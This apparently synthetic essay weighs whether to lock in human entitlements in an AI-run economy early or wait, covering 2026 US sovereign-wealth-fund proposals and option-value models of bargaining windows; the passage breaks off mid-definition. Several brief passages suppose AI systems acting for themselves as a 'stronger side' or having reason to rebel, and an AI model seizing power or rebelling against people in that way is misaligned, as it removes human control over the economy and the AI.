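# Whether to fix human entitlements in AI-run economies early or wait

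## What is being decided and why it is hard to reverse

In an AI-run economy, AI systems and the machines they direct do most of the productive work. No country has such an economy yet. If one arrives, most people will no longer be able to earn an income by working, and somebody will have to decide how large a share they receive, in what form, and on what legal footing. People must also choose when to seek an agreement. They could press for binding terms now, while employers, governments and AI companies still need people, even though nobody knows much about the economy those terms will have to fit. If they wait until that economy is easier to see, they may have nothing left to bargain with.

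### What people could claim, and from whom

An *entitlement* here means a lasting legal claim that people have on the output, assets or decisions of an AI-run economy. A one-off government payment is not an entitlement because it gives people no lasting claim.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, sort the main proposals by how much control each would give people over the capital that produces the income. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a technology that includes full robotics and could take over most paid work. A universal basic income gives everyone a claim on output only, in cash, and recipients influence the machines only by voting for the politicians who tax and regulate their owners. Universal basic services are similar, except that the state supplies housing, food or care instead of money. With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns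 shares and pays out or spends what they earn, so it can vote as a shareholder and collect dividends even from a company that moves abroad. Universal basic capital puts the shares in each citizen's name, possibly with limits on selling them. Citizens would have the most control in a deliberately extreme case, where they own equipment with a switch that lets them shut it down.

These differences matter for timing as well as fairness. A legislature can raise, trim or abolish a cash benefit quickly. Taking back shares from millions of owners is much harder, and so is replacing them if they turn out to be the wrong asset.

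One side of the bargain is people in general, meaning everyone who lives mainly from work or from transfers funded by other people's work. The other is the *stronger side*, meaning whoever gains power as automation proceeds. That could be the owners of AI companies, governments that control AI production, or AI systems acting for themselves. Governments are hard to place because an elected government may bargain on behalf of its voters today and still end up among the stronger parties, if AI comes to supply the revenue and force that it once needed citizens to provide.

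People's *leverage* is whatever they can withhold from the stronger side, or impose on it, if no agreement is reached. For example, they can strike, vote for taxes, refuse planning permission for a data centre, or back rules on which models a company may release. The *bargaining window* is the period in which they still have enough leverage to obtain an agreement worth having, and the *fallback* is what they get if nobody ever signs one.

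Automation may shrink workers' leverage because a strike hurts only if somebody needs the work. Trammell and Ho note that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution, perhaps partly because the new technology made it profitable to have educated workers living close together in cities. Such workers could organise and stop production when elites denied them political representation. If machines do the work, they argue, elites will no longer face that pressure, and the institutions that grew up under it may weaken too.

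Trammell and Ho also think this story may be too fatalistic. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to groups whose labour the market hardly values, above all the elderly. Taxpayers fund a legal system that would punish any of them who stopped paying, and such an arrangement could in principle continue after everyone's labour has lost its value. This is a fair point, but today's pensioners live among workers who vote, pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves. A society in which nearly everyone is in the pensioner's position would be new. Trammell and Ho concede that a shock, or a renegotiation among the wealthy, could upset such an equilibrium. How fast leverage is falling is an empirical question, but the possibility of a large fall is enough to matter for the decision.

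### Why both choices can be hard to undo

Most policies can be corrected. If a tax credit works badly, the next parliament can amend it. Entitlements in an AI-run economy are harder to correct, whether they are locked in early or decided later.

An entitlement fixed early protects people only to the extent that the stronger side cannot easily withdraw it, and whatever makes it hard to withdraw also tends to make it hard to repair. If a state takes a large block of shares in AI companies, investors will trade the remaining shares at prices that reflect the state's holding, and households will begin to plan around the dividend. Later replacing the shares with a different kind of claim would mean taking something from one of these groups. If people's bargaining power has fallen in the meantime, they will need the stronger side's consent for any improvement, while the stronger side may need very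 little from them to make the terms worse.

Failing to sign can be just as final. Economists place a value on keeping a choice open, but waiting keeps this one open only while people still have leverage. Once a population has no labour to withhold and its votes no longer constrain the people or systems in charge, it cannot go back and ask for the deal it passed up, and it gets the fallback instead. It could lose its leverage gradually over years, without anyone announcing that the last good chance to use it has gone.

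"Irreversible" in both cases means very costly to reverse. Revolutions happen, and so do acts of generosity. Neither is much of a plan.

### What was on the table in 2026

The question stopped being purely theoretical in 2026, at least in the United States. The most detailed proposal is the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825), which Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced on 18 June.

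Sanders describes the core of the U.S. Senate bill as a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Companies would pay by issuing new shares, diluting existing shareholders. A company with 100 shares outstanding would have to issue 100 new ones to the Treasury, which would then own half the company. The tax is not strictly one-time, because whenever the company later issued shares, including to pay its staff, it would owe the Treasury an equal number. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI data centres, AI computing hardware, large AI models or advanced robotics. Those that also run other businesses would have 90 days to split off the AI part.

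The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, put the fund's value at about $7 trillion at current valuations and the first annual payment at more than $1,000 a person. That payment is consistent with distributing 5% of the fund, or $350 billion, which is a little over $1,000 for each of roughly 340 million residents. It is less clear whether the fund would have the cash. It could not make payouts that required it to sell shares, a narrower rule than the outright ban on selling that Roll Call described in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends and acknowledged that many AI firms do not yet make a profit.

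The bill fits the definition of an entitlement well on assets and decisions, but less well on output. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and place directors on company boards, with worker welfare and public safety among its goals. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The annual payment has no such protection, because the bill authorises Congress to appropriate 5% of the fund's average value each year and lets Congress decide how the money reaches people. No individual would therefore have a claim to the $1,000, even though the public would own the shares.

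Sanders had no official cosponsors for his bill when Fortune (2026) reported on the plan in June, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. Unless both chambers pass the bill before that Congress ends in early January 2027, a sponsor would have to reintroduce it.

In an April policy document, OpenAI had proposed a milder idea, a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. According to a passage quoted in NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*, the fund could hold a diversified mix of assets in both AI companies and the wider set of firms that use AI, and policymakers and companies would work out together how to seed it. The proposal sets no size for the fund and creates no obligation. The web page for OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the company's ideas as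 "intentionally early and exploratory" and a starting point for discussion. By 9 June, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and stopped taking new ones.

The Financial Times later reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed that every leading American AI developer contribute the same share. The model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend. At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, 5% is worth about $42.6 billion, or some $125 per resident. If Anthropic and SpaceX (the owner of the AI developer xAI) also contributed 5%, the total would be around $400 per resident, based on the lower bounds of $900 billion and $1 trillion that PYMNTS gave for their valuations in *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes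 in AI* (2026). A 5% annual payout on that total would give each resident about $20 a year. The stake might grow enormously, but at 2026 prices it is far smaller than the Sanders plan. In early July, *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (Axios, 2026) described the conversations as very preliminary and noted that a deal would probably need an act of Congress.

President Trump is interested in making the public a partner in AI companies but has not settled on a plan. On 5 June he told reporters that doing so would be "a beautiful thing" and added, "We'll look into that", Axios reported in *Trump* (2026). People in the industry were then suggesting stakes of 1 to 5%. Later that month, Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred to put the shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard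 Lutnick wanted a type of sovereign wealth fund. Officials had made no decision, and executives at Microsoft and Meta had reacted coldly. In late August, Zuckerman (2026) was still debating whether such a fund was a good idea in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*

The OpenAI offer gives some sense of how leverage works in practice. It became public while the White House was deciding when the company could release its most powerful models widely, and one investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that it looked like a political move to win favour with the administration. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Altman first pitched the idea in 2025. Still, companies have more reason to offer shares to a government that can delay their products. But Axios and Zuckerman both point out that a government that owns part of an AI company has a financial reason to go easy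 on it. A badly designed stake could move the government towards the stronger side and leave people with less leverage than before.

### A two-period example

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose there are only two possible entitlement designs. Design A gives people shares in AI companies, roughly as the Sanders bill would. Design B gives them a claim on tax revenue from the whole economy. Suppose also that the future economy will take one of two equally likely forms. In economy A, a few AI companies keep most of the profits, so shares are the better entitlement. In economy B, competition drives the price of AI down to its cost and the gains go to landowners, energy producers and firms that merely use AI, so even a half stake in every AI company would be worth relatively little.

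The right design is worth 100 to people, the wrong one 40, and no agreement 10. The units are arbitrary.

| | Economy A | Economy B |
|---|---|---|
| Sign design A | 100 | 40 |
| Sign design B | 40 | 100 |
| No agreement | 10 | 10 |

People may sign in the first period or wait for the second. If they sign in the first, they have to guess, and either design has an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 40 = 70.

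The value of waiting depends on two more probabilities. The first, *h*, is the *closing chance*, the probability that the bargaining window shuts before the next chance to sign. If it shuts, people receive the fallback of 10. The second, *q*, is the probability that waiting reveals which design is right. If the window is still open and people have learned which design is right, they sign it and receive 100. If the window is open but they have learned nothing, they guess as before, and their prospects are again worth 70.

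The example assumes that signing is final, that the stronger side keeps its word, and that delay does no harm apart from the risk that the window closes. It also treats *h* and *q* as independent. In practice they may well rise together, because the surest way to learn how an AI-run economy works is to watch AI take over the work, and people lose leverage as that happens. Finally, the example assumes that the wrong design, at 40, still beats no agreement, at 10. Someone who believes a bad agreement could be worse than none, for instance because it puts the government on the companies' side, would replace the 40 with a lower number.

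The example also treats the whole problem as one of *risk*, where the outcome is unknown but the probabilities are known. A life insurer cannot tell when a given customer will die, but it has mortality tables with odds that its competitors would also accept. Under *deep uncertainty*, people cannot agree on the probabilities or trust the ones on offer. The timing of AI entitlements looks more like this. We have no record of past bargaining windows from which to estimate *h*, and two well-informed people could put it at 5% and 60% without either making an obvious mistake. The even odds on the two economies are also assumed for convenience. The example shows only what follows from chosen values of *h* and *q*.

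Those who favor waiting argue that terms set before much is known will probably be wrong, and that waiting to learn more is worth some risk of ending up with no entitlement. Those who favor fixing terms early think a flawed entitlement is far better than none, and doubt that people will ever again be in such a good position to get one. Others would secure a *guaranteed minimum* now, which is a limited entitlement, and decide everything above it later.

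## The case for waiting until more is known

People can favor waiting without trusting AI companies or future governments. The best argument for waiting comes from environmental economics, where economists showed in the 1970s that an irreversible project can be a mistake today even if its expected benefits exceed its costs. Some writers on AI have reached similar conclusions because they worry that people will fix the wrong economic terms, or bind their descendants to moral views that later look terrible.

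### Why a worthwhile project can be a mistake today

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the argument in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) applied similar reasoning to a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests.

Suppose a government can clear a forest for farmland this year, or wait and decide next year. If it clears the forest, it cannot get the old one back. Nobody knows yet how valuable the standing forest is, but biologists will finish a survey before next year's decision. A conventional cost-benefit study would estimate the average value of clearing the forest and the average value of keeping it permanently, and recommend whichever is higher.

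That is the wrong comparison. A government that leaves the forest alone this year has not promised to keep it for good. It can read the survey, keep the forest if it turns out to be valuable, and clear it if it does not. So the analyst should find the best choice for each possible survey result and then take the average. The conventional study averages first and then makes one choice for every case. In a simplified version of the notation in Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, where K is the future benefit of keeping the forest and C the future benefit of clearing it:

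E[max(K, C)] ≥ max(E[K], E[C])

E stands for expected value, the average weighted by probability. The left side is the value of choosing after the survey, and the right side is the value of choosing before it. The left side is larger whenever the survey could reverse the choice. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, used the right side anyway.

Henry proved that this habit leads to irreversible decisions more often than is optimal. The result holds even for a decision maker who cares only about the average outcome, so preferring to wait does not require risk aversion.

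*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) gives a numerical example. An investment costs 1 and has an even chance of returning 4 or nothing. Its expected profit is ½ × 4 − 1 = 1, so an investor who had to choose now or never would invest. If the investor can instead wait one period and learn the return first, they will invest only if it is 4. They then have an even chance of making a profit of 3 or keeping their money, which gives an expected profit of 1.5 before discounting for the delay. If a profit next period is worth 90% as much as one today, waiting is worth 1.35 and is better than investing at once. Investing at once is better only if next period's profit is worth less than two-thirds as much as today's.

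### Splitting up the value of waiting

Postponing can pay for two reasons. The decision maker may learn something, and the project may still be there to carry out later. Traeger keeps these apart by comparing four quantities:

- *A* is the value of acting now.
- *N* is the value of never acting.
- *P* is the value of postponing if the project stays available but the decision maker learns nothing in the meantime.
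- *L* is the value of postponing if the project stays available and the uncertainty clears up before the next decision.

The *net present value* of acting is A − N, the advantage of acting now over never acting. *Simple option value* is P − N, the value of still being able to act later even if nothing is learned. *Quasi-option value* is L − P, the further value of being able to use new information, given that one has postponed. Traeger's rule is to act now only if

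net present value > quasi-option value + simple option value.

The right side adds up to L − N, so the rule reduces to A > L. Splitting L − N into two parts shows how much of the benefit of waiting depends on learning.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who study business investment, use a different measure. Their *real option value* is max(A, L) − max(A, N), the best result available when one can decide now or later minus the best result available when the choice is now or never.

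The two-period example is a special case of this scheme in which the bargaining window is certain to stay open (*h* = 0) and people are certain to learn which design is right (*q* = 1).

| Quantity | How to calculate it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value | A − N = 70 − 10 | 60 |
| Simple option value | P − N = 70 − 10 | 60 |
| Quasi-option value | L − P = 100 − 70 | 30 |
| Real option value | max(70, 100) − max(70, 10) | 30 |

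People should wait, because they can expect 100 if they do and 70 if they sign at once. A conventional study would recommend signing at once, which has a net present value of 60, but simple option value and quasi-option value add up to 90. Simple option value is 60, which cancels the whole net present value, because people can make the same guess next period without losing anything. The other 30 is quasi-option value, which comes from learning.

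People in this example gain from learning by using the news to pick the other design, whereas Traeger's investor uses it to drop a bad project. They never want to drop the agreement, since even the wrong design is better than none. Someone can therefore be certain that people should have an entitlement and still think it is too early to choose one.

Fisher held that the environmental and financial measures of option value were equivalent, arguing that postponing has value only because waiting brings learning. Traeger shows that they can differ, partly because of simple option value. This matters a good deal for entitlements, because even a population that expects to learn nothing would lose 60 if it could never sign later.

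### What people could learn by waiting

In the example, people need to learn only one thing, but in reality they need to learn many more. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, worked through four scenarios for the American economy over the next thirty years. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, a task they thought would be exceedingly difficult. The responses they considered grew more drastic with each scenario.

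| What AI does over thirty years | Responses the scenario brings in |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises by 0.5 percentage points a year, and all incomes rise in proportion | Raise spending and cut taxes to keep both in line with a larger economy |
| Growth is the same, but all the extra income goes to the richest fifth | More progressive taxes and benefits |
| Growth and inequality are the same, and 2% fewer people work | Unemployment insurance, wage insurance and retraining |
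| Productivity growth rises by 1 point a year, 6% fewer people work, and capital owners in the richest fifth take all the extra income | Public jobs, universal basic income, higher taxes on capital, public ownership of businesses |

The entitlements now under discussion appear only in the last row, and getting them wrong would be expensive. Dynan and colleagues calculate that a basic income of $15,000 a person would cost more than $5 trillion a year, nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and debt interest. A country that set one up for the last scenario but found itself in the first would be paying for a very large programme without having the kind of problem it was meant to solve.

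Even someone sure that the last scenario is coming would have trouble drafting the terms. Dynan and colleagues call it a "daunting challenge" to define an AI firm for tax purposes. If AI becomes an ordinary part of every business, a list of business lines like the one in the Sanders bill may soon be out of date. Much of the new wealth may also build up in companies before they sell shares to the public, so a fund limited to listed shares would miss it. But a fund that invested in private companies would be complicated to run and could suffer embarrassing losses. These choices will be easier to judge once it is clear where the profits went.

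People may also change their minds about what they want. Dynan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey that asked 12,000 Americans how people should get an income if robots and AI did almost all paid work. A guaranteed public job was the most popular answer, at 39%, while 31% preferred a monthly cash payment to every adult and 24% were not sure. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents mostly still live in a world of jobs. Dynan and colleagues ask whether attitudes to work would change if job losses became widespread. If attitudes did change, an entitlement built around guaranteed jobs might no longer suit its recipients.

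All four scenarios are mild by the standard of an AI-run economy, since most people of working age still have jobs even in the last one. The range of possible futures is wider than the table shows, so there is more to learn by waiting. But the table also leaves out the harshest outcomes, in which people would most need an entitlement already in place.

### Whether the problem will be as large as people fear

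Another reason to wait is that an early agreement could rest on a false premise. The think tank ITIF (2026) argues that AI would erode the tax base only if labour's share of national income fell dramatically and stayed low for many years. It considers this highly unlikely, because workers who lose their jobs to AI will mostly move into new occupations, as workers did during earlier technological changes. It concludes that governments should not redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will decline.

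Earlier machines could not do most of the new jobs they created. People worry that AI could, so the historical record is weaker evidence here than ITIF suggests. Still, statistics can show whether displaced workers find new work at decent pay. A government that rebuilds its tax system before it has those data is guessing whether they will.

The economist Alex Tabarrok allows labour's share to collapse and still finds the problem manageable. In September 2026 he summarised his calculation in Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*. Labour income is the size of the economy multiplied by labour's share of it, so a smaller share of a much larger economy can be worth more. Tabarrok assumes that without AI, output per person would grow by 2% a year and workers would receive 60% of it. He then asks how far labour's share could fall over ten years before workers as a group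 ended up poorer than they would have been without AI. If AI raises annual growth to *g*, the break-even share is

60% × (1.02 / (1 + *g*))¹⁰.

The break-even share is about 45% at 5% growth and 28% at 10% growth. If labour's share falls below the break-even share, workers need transfers to make up the difference and keep their total income on its old path. Tabarrok applies this to three stylised views of AI.

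| View of AI | Annual growth | Labour's share after ten years | Transfer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It replaces few tasks profitably | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% of GDP |
| It automates work but also creates new tasks for people | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| It displaces three-quarters of labour income | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% of GDP |

In the last row, a transfer of about 5% of GDP fully compensates workers even though they receive less than a quarter of national income. Tabarrok adds that governments could provide much of this by taxing work less. Federal payroll taxes alone come to about 6% of GDP, and a broad consumption tax could replace them.

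This supports the case for waiting. On Tabarrok's figures for the last row, the owners of capital would receive about four times as much as they would have without AI, assuming they get everything that does not go to labour. The transfer would take about 7% of that. If growth is as fast as the optimists expect, a settlement reached in ten years would cost the owners little, and people would have lost little by not demanding it sooner.

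However, the calculation depends heavily on its assumptions. It covers workers as a group, and Tabarrok says some occupations could lose badly even if the total holds up. It also assumes that growth and displacement happen together. He says redistribution becomes very difficult if labour's share falls steeply while growth stays ordinary. His most dramatic case still leaves workers with 22.9% of GDP. If their share fell to zero, the transfer needed after ten years of 10% growth would be the entire break-even share, 28% of GDP.

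Tabarrok's benchmark is also modest, since it keeps workers where they would have been without AI and gives them no part of the gains. He calculates that the owners of capital would have to give up only a small amount, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone could still make them do so.

### Leaving the largest questions open

Some of the best-known arguments for delay concern moral knowledge and have little to do with tax. The people who make them think on a very different timescale.

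*Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares 2022) considers what should happen if a small group ends up controlling the first extremely powerful AI. Soares, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), expects that some such group will have to stop others from destroying the world with the same technology, but he thinks it should then refrain from deciding how the future goes. He does not want it to make permanent the moral opinions of a company, a nation or even all of present-day humanity, and he asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make theirs permanent two thousand years ago.

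Soares wants people to end the period of acute danger before they make any lasting decisions, and not to rush those decisions afterward. He says a short reflection is better than a long one if it is enough. He thinks it would not work, for example, for all of humanity to settle every aspect of the future at once in a binding vote.

The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a pause they call the *long reflection*. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects their early statements of the idea. In a 2018 interview, MacAskill pointed out that Aristotle defended slavery despite being brilliant and morally serious, and said that people today probably hold some equally bad views without noticing. He therefore puts a lot of weight on "moral option value", the value of being able to act on better moral knowledge later. He thinks humanity should first reduce the risk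 of extinction to almost nothing. It could then spend perhaps ten thousand years working out what is worth pursuing before it commits to anything. In another interview he suggested a million years, and even that would be short if civilisation lasts for billions.

MacAskill has also argued that once people can make AI systems do as they are told, they can let those systems run the economy without yet deciding what is ultimately right or wrong. He considered an early settlement in which each of ten billion people would get an equal share of the universe, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and could then trade. He thought this would probably turn out pretty well, but he was reluctant to settle for it because, if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might miss it.

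Ord's version, in *The Precipice* (2020), is less extreme. He thinks it would be worth spending centuries on reflection before any major irreversible change. Ordinary life and most kinds of progress would continue in the meantime. People would hold back only from actions that could settle a large part of the long-term future, and before each of those they would need to be confident about the broad shape of their goal.

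By that test, most proposals from 2026 are harmless. A payment that Congress has to approve each year does not lock in anything about the long-term future. A permanent division of all AI capital might, especially if AI systems enforced it. It would also mean taking a position on questions that hardly anyone has thought about for long. In a February 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, for example, MacAskill proposed paying AI systems for their work, partly to give them less reason to rebel. An agreement that reserved all output for humans forever would rule that out.

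The reflection that Soares and MacAskill both recommend begins only after someone has made the world safe, so that people can take as long as they like. Soares thinks the most likely outcome is that nobody manages this. If a small group does, everyone else will depend on its restraint. Soares is fairly optimistic about that restraint. He thinks people capable of solving alignment will tend to see why they should not decide everything themselves, and he reports that the serious researchers he knows are trying to avoid doing so. But he was judging the character of some researchers in 2022, and his judgement gives much less comfort if the stronger side turns out to be a government or a company's shareholders.

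MacAskill is warier. He told Wiblin that any single actor probably has the wrong moral views and would still have them after reflecting, so power should stay widely distributed. For now, he favors an intermediate state from which society can steer itself towards something better. He compared it to the American Constitutional Convention, which fixed a process for making decisions and left the outcomes open. Although MacAskill is a leading advocate of putting off the deepest questions, Forethought, the research group where he works, would start early on the question of sharing power. Its *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists agreements to share power after AGI among the solutions that are feasible only if people work on them beforehand.

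Ord also makes an exception to his principle of keeping as many options open as possible. He would fix a small number of constraints now to protect the other options. He suggests constitutions as a model because people can change them, but only with difficulty. The reasoning behind a guaranteed minimum is similar.

### Information has to arrive in time to be used

All of these arguments depend on people learning something while they wait. According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, there is nothing to gain from delay if further information cannot resolve the ignorance.

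In the two-period example with *h* still at 0, waiting is worth 70 + 30*q*, where *q* is the chance that people learn which design is right. That comes to 100 if they are certain to learn and 70 if they have no chance of learning. Signing at once is also worth 70, so when there is no chance of learning, any loss from delay makes signing better. If people who wait miss a first round of dividends worth 15, waiting is better only if 30*q* is more than 15, which means they need a better than even chance of learning the answer.

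Waiting for information is also only useful if the information could change what people do. If one design were better in both economies, finding out which economy had arrived would be worth nothing. A design that does well in both makes waiting less valuable. Suppose some design C were worth 80 in either economy. People could sign it now and get 80 for certain, so waiting for full knowledge would gain them 20 instead of 30. If C were worth 95, they would gain only 5. Anyone arguing for delay has to show that no such design is available. Dynan and colleagues stress the value of policies that work in several scenarios, and evidently hope that some such designs are available.

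Environmental economists have tried to measure the value of waiting for information, known as quasi-option value, with mixed results. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but quasi-option value mattered considerably less to the decision than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. By contrast, in a survey of only 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents put a price on committing early that was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result is strong evidence about AI, but together they are a reason not to assume that learning is very valuable just because uncertainty is large.

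Timing is a further difficulty, because facts about the economy do not help until somebody has measured them and a legislature has agreed on what to do. Dynan and colleagues point to the "China shock", the damage that a surge of Chinese imports did to many American manufacturing towns. Much of the policy discussion took place only after the economic and social harm had become deeply entrenched, so although waiting produced knowledge, much of it came too late to help the people harmed.

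Dynan and colleagues grant that a government that waits can aim its policies at the problems that actually appear. But they warn that in their harshest scenario, waiting until the shift towards capital is beyond doubt might rule out some responses, because those who gained from it would have become more powerful. Instead of simply waiting, they suggest, the government could start small, with limited help for displaced workers or modest purchases of shares through a sovereign wealth fund, and expand these if the need grows. Or it could legislate triggers, such as a rule that it begins buying shares once capital's share of national income passes a set level. They think such insurance might not cost much, though they do not estimate the cost.

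A trigger is a clever compromise because it lets the size of the response depend on information that nobody has yet. But its supporters would still have to win agreement on the threshold and the response now, and count on later governments not to repeal the law just before it took effect.

The philosopher Lukas Gloor raised a related objection to arguments from option value in 2018, in a passage that MichaelA quotes. Gloor was discussing whether to leave the prevention of future suffering to wiser descendants. He argued that this works if thoughtful and well-meaning people end up in control, but that most of the bad outcomes will already have been averted in that case. He saw the danger mainly in futures where events pass a point of no return and such people never get to decide. He accepted that option value still counts for something. The same objection applies to waiting on entitlements,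 because better knowledge is most useful if people still have the power to act on it, and in that case they also least need an early agreement.

In Arrow and Fisher's problem, a government that leaves a forest standing this year can still clear it next year without anyone else's consent. The OECD notes that climate policy is harder because the planet keeps warming while governments wait to learn more. AI entitlements also differ from the forest, because people who put off an agreement about AI will need the stronger side's consent when they come back to it.

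## How a closing window changes the value of waiting

So far, the two-period example has assumed that people who wait can still sign in the second period. If the bargaining window may instead close before then, with probability *h*, waiting to learn more is worthwhile only when *h* is below a threshold, which we can calculate from the example.

### The break-even closing chance

Take the best case for waiting, in which people are certain to learn which design is right (*q* = 1). Waiting then brings 10 if the window shuts and 100 if it stays open, so it is worth

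10*h* + 100(1 − *h*) = 100 − 90*h*.

Signing at once is worth 70. Compared with that, waiting gains 30 if the window stays open and loses 60 if it shuts. Waiting is therefore better only if the window is more than twice as likely to stay open as to shut, which means *h* is below 1/3. Someone who estimates *h* at 5% should wait, because waiting is then worth 95.5, but at 60% it is worth only 46 and they should sign.

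If people may learn nothing, an open window is worth only 70 + 30*q*, as before, and waiting is worth

10*h* + (1 − *h*)(70 + 30*q*).

This equals 70 when 30*q* = *h*(60 + 30*q*), so the break-even closing chance is

*h* = *q* / (*q* + 2).

| Chance of learning the right design (*q*) | Highest closing chance worth accepting (*h*) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0 |

Someone who favors waiting and expects a one-in-five chance of a clear answer should accept at most a 9% risk that the window will close.

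Other payoffs would move the limit. The next table keeps *q* at 1 and changes one thing at a time.

| Change to the example | Value of signing now | Break-even *h* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 0.33 |
| The wrong design is worth 0, less than no agreement | 50 | 0.56 |
| The fallback is 40 | 70 | 0.50 |
| Some design is worth 80 in both economies | 80 | 0.22 |

Two people who agree about *h* can therefore still disagree about waiting. One may favor it because they fear a harmful agreement, or trust the stronger side to be fairly generous without one. The other may oppose it because they think a decent all-purpose design already exists.

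The formula also treats closing and learning as independent. Suppose *q* is 0.5 and *h* is 0.20, which makes waiting and signing equal in value. If the window has a 0.4 chance of closing in futures where people would have learned the answer and no chance in the rest, the overall chance is still 0.20. But waiting is then worth only 67, because the window closes only in futures where waiting would have helped. If the two chances were swapped, waiting would be worth 73. The first pattern is more plausible, since people would learn mainly by watching AI take over their work.

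All these figures also depend on signed agreements surviving whatever closes the window. A closing window is a reason to sign early only if the agreement will still hold once people lose the leverage that won it. If the same event also voided agreements, signing early would be worth only 70 − 60*h*, which is less than the 100 − 90*h* from waiting for every *h* below 1. People who were certain to learn would then do better to wait, however fast the window was closing.

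### Why a positive option value is not enough

In Traeger's notation, a closing chance changes *P* and *L*, the values of postponing without and with learning, because with probability *h* people end up with *N*, the value of never acting. Simple option value, which was *P* − *N*, becomes

[*hN* + (1 − *h*)*P*] − *N* = (1 − *h*)(*P* − *N*),

and quasi-option value, which was *L* − *P*, becomes

[*hN* + (1 − *h*)*L*] − [*hN* + (1 − *h*)*P*] = (1 − *h*)(*L* − *P*).

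Both shrink by the same factor, 1 − *h*. The net present value of signing now stays at 60, because people who sign now don't need the window to stay open. Signing now is therefore better if 60 is more than 90(1 − *h*), which again means *h* is above 1/3.

| Closing chance | Simple option value | Quasi-option value | Sum | Real option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
| 1/3 | 40 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
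| 0.6 | 24 | 12 | 36 | 0 |

Quasi-option value is still 12 in the bottom row, where waiting is clearly a mistake. Traeger makes the general point that both components can be positive even when it is best to act at once, because they measure what a person who has already postponed can still hope for. People might therefore learn a great deal by waiting, but that doesn't refute the case for signing, because waiting could still be too risky.

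In the table, when the chance that the window closes rises from 0 to 1/3, people lose 10 because they may be unable to use what they learn, and 20 because they may be unable to sign anything at all. The second loss, two-thirds of the total, is a loss of simple option value.

### Terms that get worse gradually

The window may close gradually rather than suddenly. People might always be able to get some agreement, but on worse terms each year. *Strategic investment under uncertainty*, a survey of how firms time investments, draws a similar distinction for a firm that expects competitors. If the firm can foresee when they will enter, they act as a steady cost of waiting. If they arrive at random, they act as a risk of a sudden drop in profit. In both cases, the firm should invest earlier than it would without them.

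Suppose that people who wait are sure to learn the right design, but can then obtain only a fraction *k* of its gain of 90 over the fallback. Waiting is then worth 10 + 90*k*, which is more than the 70 from fixing entitlements early only if *k* is more than two-thirds. If learning is imperfect, *k* has to be more than 2/(*q* + 2), which is 80% if *q* is 0.5 and 91% if *q* is 0.2.

Even a slow decline uses up this margin over several years. Suppose the answer is certain to arrive eventually, and each year of delay reduces people's remaining gain by a fixed percentage. Leaving aside any discount for delay, the longest wait that is still worthwhile for them is as follows.

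| Loss per year | Longest wait worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 2% | 20 years |
| 5% | just under 8 years |
| 10% | just under 4 years |
| 20% | just under 2 years |

The table also applies to a sudden closure with the same yearly probability. If people needed the full thirty years of Dynan and colleagues' scenarios to learn which scenario they were in, waiting would be worthwhile only if the yearly loss were below about 1.3%.

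One advantage of gradual decline is that people who monitor the terms can stop waiting and sign before they have lost a third of the gain. For that to happen, somebody must notice the decline and get a population to act on a change of a few percentage points a year.

### When people can sign at any time

Real negotiations don't come in two periods. McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a firm or government that can pay a fixed cost at any moment for a project whose value keeps changing. One of their examples is a canal through Everglades National Park. Dixit and Pindyck later made the resulting rule a standard part of investment theory. Applied to an entitlement, it needs six quantities:

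- *V* is the present value of everything the agreement would bring people if they signed today.
- *I* is what they give up for good by signing. This could include planning permission for data centres, a promise not to raise certain taxes, and whatever fallback they would otherwise have had.
- *r* is the yearly discount rate.
- *d* is the benefit people miss in a year without an agreement, as a fraction of *V*. On average, *V* grows at *r* − *d* a year.
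- *s* is the volatility of *V*, meaning the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes.
- *λ* is the yearly rate at which people lose the option to sign. The chance that they still have it after *t* years is e^(−*λt*).

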